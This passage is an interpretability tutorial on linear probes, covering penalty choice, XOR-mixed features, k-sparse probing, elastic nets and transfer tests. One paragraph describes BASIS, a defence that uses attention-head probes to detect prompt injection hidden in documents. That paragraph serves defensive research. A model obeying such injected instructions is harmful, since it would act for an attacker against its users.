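L1's advantage in the first table depends on a and the XOR each having its own coordinate. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) for a and (0.71, −0.71) for the XOR, keeps the information in the activations the same but changes the results. The table shows the surviving fraction of the gap for s = 2 and t = 1.

| Weight penalty | Features along the coordinates | Features at 45 degrees to them |
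|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| L2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.33 | 1 |

After the rotation, switching a on in training moves the first coordinate by 2.12 and the second by 0.71. An L1 penalty puts all the weight on the first coordinate, where the effects of a and the XOR add up. When b is present, those effects partly cancel in that coordinate, and the gap between a on and a off shrinks by two-thirds. An L∞ penalty gives the coordinates equal weights, which happens to match a's direction exactly. An L2 penalty gives the same result before and after the rotation because rotating a vector does not change its length.

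Ng proved a related result in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004). If only a few inputs matter, the number of training examples that logistic regression needs under an L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With an L2 penalty, or any other method whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are rotated, the worst case grows at least in proportion to that number, because the method cannot exploit the fact that only a few coordinates matter.

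Whether an L1 penalty makes sense depends on where in the network the researcher fits the probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains that neuron outputs form a "privileged basis". Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single number, so single neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. The running sum that passes from one transformer layer to the next has no such step, so there is little reason to expect features to lie along its coordinates. An L1 penalty also makes sense for the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, because training favours having only a few of them active at a time.

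Rescaling the inputs can also undo L2's protection. Researchers often divide each activation by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, so that the penalty treats small and large activations alike. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) treats all dimensions alike to keep a few high-variance ones from dominating the probe. But if a and the XOR lie along separate coordinates, rescaling makes them equally salient, and the surviving fraction under L2 falls from 0.60 to 0. With the noise from the earlier example, it falls to 0.23, because noise makes up more of the variance along the XOR's coordinate. When every coordinate mixes thousands of features, rescaling should change their relative salience much less.

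### Four ways to read the same neurons

In the dense layer that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs, neither a nor the XOR lies along a coordinate. For two chosen inputs a and b, the neurons fall into classes A, B1, B2 and C from the earlier truth table. All four classes output 0.05 when neither input is present. Only A and B1 respond to a alone (0.15), only A and B2 respond to b alone (0.15), and only A responds to both together (0.25).

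Suppose a researcher fits a readout without a constant term to examples in which b is absent. The weights on the four classes must sum to zero for the reading to be 0 when a is also absent. The weights on A and B1 must sum to 1/0.15, or 6.67, for the reading to be 1 when a is present, so the weights on B2 and C must sum to −6.67. The training examples don't constrain how either sum is split between its two classes, so the penalty determines the split, which in turn determines the reading when b is present.

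We calculated the readings below from Newgas's truth table. Each of the four sparse readouts uses two classes, the fewest that can satisfy both conditions.

| Readout | Weights on A, B1, B2, C | Reading, only b present | Reading, both present | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 norm | 3.33, 3.33, −3.33, −3.33 | 0 | 0.83 | a |
| Sparse, A and B2 | 6.67, 0, −6.67, 0 | 0 | 1.67 | a |
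| Sparse, A and C | 6.67, 0, 0, −6.67 | 1 | 1.67 | a or b |
| Sparse, B1 and B2 | 0, 6.67, −6.67, 0 | −1 | 0 | a and not b |
| Sparse, B1 and C | 0, 6.67, 0, −6.67 | 0 | 0 | a and not b |

The L2 readout recovers a even when it is trained without any examples containing b. While b is absent, the neurons in A and B1 behave identically, so L2 spreads the weight evenly over them, and it does the same for B2 and C. When b switches on, it raises A and B2 by the same amount, and their opposite weights cancel. The result also holds when the classes differ in size. With the penalty on individual neurons and the class sizes in Newgas's layer, the total weights on A, B1, B2 and C are 5, 1.67, −5 and −1.67, and the readings with b present are 0 and 1.25.

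Three of the four sparse readouts fail. When b is present, "a or b" is always true and "a and not b" is always false, so each of these probes gives the same answer for every input and scores 50% on a balanced test. This is the collapse Marks feared, although none of the three readouts computes XOR.

An L1 penalty is the same for all five readouts, since each readout's absolute weights sum to 13.33. Noise in the training data would break the tie.

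With a constant term, the smallest L2 readout still recovers a, and its readings are 0.1 and 0.8 when b is present. A sparse readout now needs only one class, which determines what it detects. B2 gives a, B1 gives "a and not b", and both A and C give "a or b".

In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas compares the weights that read a and the XOR correctly in all four cases. XOR needs larger weights, so Newgas predicts that regularisation (a penalty on weights) should disfavour it, and that probes should still work when b changes. The truth table supports this for the L2 norm, which is 16.3 for an exact readout of XOR and 6.8 for an exact readout of a. In a footnote, Newgas adds that under one norm some choices of the layer's parameters reverse the result, although one of the two probes would still be favoured. Counting non-zero weights reverses the result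 in this table, because an exact readout of a uses all four classes and an exact readout of XOR uses only three.

These calculations ignore all inputs except a and b. Noise from other active inputs would make spreading the weight over many neurons even more advantageous.

### Probes with at most k weights

Researchers sometimes want sparse weights so they can tell which neurons carry a feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed this approach in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. Here k limits the number of weights, not the number of features active in an input.

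Choosing which k neurons to use is difficult because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 11 billion sets of three, so trying every set quickly becomes impractical. The simplest methods score each neuron separately and keep the top k. The score can be the difference between the neuron's average output on positive and negative examples, or the mutual information between its output and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Another method fits a probe to the whole layer with an L1 penalty and ranks neurons by their weights.

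Ranking neurons separately can miss a set that works well only in combination, so Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refits on the rest and repeats until k are left. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can find a provably best set, but it is practical only for small k. To save time, both methods start from a shortlist of the neurons whose average activations differ most between classes. Every method ends by refitting a logistic regression on the chosen neurons alone.

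"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" applies sparse probing to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, it looks for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. Many single neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed outputs of three such neurons separated "social security" almost completely from every other word combination observed.

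Three neurons are enough because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, which is an extreme case of input sparsity. Each neuron responds to many phrases, but the three share few besides "social security", so only that phrase gives a high total.

In the middle layers, some features seemed to have their own neuron. Setting a single "French" neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. The same kind of intervention in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, while others split into narrower features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations and shouting.

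A feature that needs several neurons may not be in superposition. If one neuron detects it poorly and three detect it well, the three might represent separate basic features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a network could represent with one neuron for each of its three parts. An "athlete" feature could be the union of neurons for particular sports. Checking which neurons are active together identifies a union, since each athlete activates only one of its neurons, but it cannot distinguish an AND of several features from superposition.

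Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. Neurons A and B1 in Newgas's table are redundant in this way when b is absent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons found so far and searching again. In Newgas's table, this would find both classes and show that they respond differently when b is present.

### Sparse probes in recent work

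Many researchers now use k-sparse probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders and similar sets of learned directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores each set by how well its best one or five directions solve 113 yes-or-no tasks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 1, 20 and 100 autoencoder outputs, ranked by mutual information. It repeats the ranking within each round of cross-validation so that the held-out examples don't influence which outputs the probe uses.

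*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how widely concepts are spread across an autoencoder's outputs. It fitted probes for laughter, emotion and accent to all the outputs, then refitted them on only those with the largest weights. If the score hardly drops, a few outputs carry enough information to detect the concept. But as the Newgas example shows, a large weight in one fit does not rule out other outputs that would have done equally well.

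A sparse probe can also score highly by using a neuron that mainly responds to something else. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared ordinary neurons with the features of transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from a few active features at a time. On the 113 tasks, the neurons did at least as well as the transcoder features in every model. Transcoders did better at detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such phrases, and the neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988.

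They then looked at the text that activated each selected neuron or feature most strongly. It contained the target phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in close to zero for neurons. The high AUC is compatible with the near-zero figure for neurons because the phrases are rare. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the negatives resemble ordinary text, an AUC of 0.988 means that about 1,200 other tokens score higher than a typical occurrence of the phrase.

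### Combining L1 and L2

The elastic net combines the two penalties. It minimises the probe's errors plus

λ[α‖w‖₁ + ((1 − α)/2)‖w‖₂²]

where λ sets the overall strength and α sets the balance, from pure L2 at α = 0 to pure L1 at α = 1. Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, lists situations in which L1 alone can give poor results, including when inputs greatly outnumber examples and when inputs are highly correlated. Probes on language models often face both.

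In Newgas's truth table, all five readouts are tied under L1, so even a small L2 term selects the evenly spread one, which recovers a. When a and the XOR lie along separate coordinates, the L1 term can still remove the XOR. For s = 2 and t = 1, between 60% and 100% of the gap remains, depending on the strength of the L1 term. The strength of the penalty therefore affects the direction, unlike with a single norm.

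Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use elastic-net probes to defend language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model has to process. The probes' inputs are not activations but measurements of how much of each head's attention goes to the developer's instructions as opposed to the document. One probe detects whether the document contains an injected instruction, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. The system rejects the input only if both probes give a positive result. Because each measurement comes from a single attention head, the non-zero weights identify the heads that the probe relies on, which weights on arbitrary coordinates could not do.

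### Checking which feature the probe found

No penalty guarantees that the probe has found *a* instead of some function of *a* and *b*, so a researcher has to test it on inputs where *b* changes. Marks did this with probes for the truth of statements about cities. A probe trained on statements that began with "Alice" worked well on those that began with "Bob", but a probe trained on plain statements did worse on negated ones.

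Salience could explain the difference. In statements without "not", truth has the same labels as its XOR with "contains 'not'". That XOR tracks whether the city and country match, which is useful to a language model, so the model probably represents it strongly. The XOR of truth and "Alice" has no obvious use, so the model may represent it too weakly to affect the probe. Marks's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because negation could also change how the model represents truth in other ways.

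A transfer test can also estimate the XOR's salience. For a difference-of-means probe, if a fraction f of the gap remains when b changes, the length of the XOR's direction relative to a's is √((1 − f)/(1 + f)). For example, if half the gap remains, the XOR's direction is about 0.58 times as long as a's. This assumes the two directions are orthogonal and b has no other effect on how the network represents a.

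The test set should include each suspected feature both with and without the target, and the researcher should report accuracy for each combination. A probe that scores 100% when a suspected feature is absent and 50% when it is present averages 75%, which could look like the probe is weak in general. Suspected features can include combinations of words. Marks thought that the XOR of "the review contains 'great'" and "the proposed answer is 'positive'" could help a probe guess whether the answer is correct, even if the model had not understood the review.

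The choice of negative examples also affects what a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a dataset containing only people's names cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is about politics". If the negatives are random words instead, "is a politician" looks the same as "is a person". They also found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed positives and false alarms) above 0.95. More than half of its activity was on other text, mostly section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to lower the score.

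Once a test has exposed a problem, the researcher can add examples with b to the training set. The number needed depends on the fitting method. Without noise, two examples with b, one with a and one without, are enough to remove the XOR from the widest-gap direction, because any weight on the XOR would narrow the gap for that pair. The difference of means needs many more. In the example with s = 2 and t = 1, including b in 10% of the training examples raises the surviving fraction only from 0.60 to 0.67, and b must be present in half of them to remove the XOR completely.

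Tests on new inputs still measure only what a probe can read, and stronger claims need an intervention. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) combines sparse probing with such a test in SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. The method ranks autoencoder features by how much more active they are on one concept, such as birds, than on others. It then finds the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every feature. Baker suppresses those features to remove the concept from an image, or adds their directions to insert it into another.

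Baker sets the removal strength using a second probe on the raw activations, which can detect the concept even through features that the sparse probe left out. The method uses the weakest edit that leaves the concept detectable by this second probe in at most 5% of the image regions where it was detectable before. Later layers could restore the concept, so Baker also generates the edited images and checks them with a separate classifier. Baker reports good results for both removal and insertion.

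If a probe may have mixed a with a XOR b, a researcher can test whether the network uses the XOR by intervening both with and without b. When b is absent, adding the mixed direction imitates a switching on, which also switches the XOR on. When b is present, a switching on would turn the XOR off, so adding the direction pushes the XOR the wrong way. If the network uses the XOR, the intervention should have different effects in the two cases. If the effects are the same, the XOR may be readable but unused, in which case its share of the probe's direction matters for detection but not for steering.
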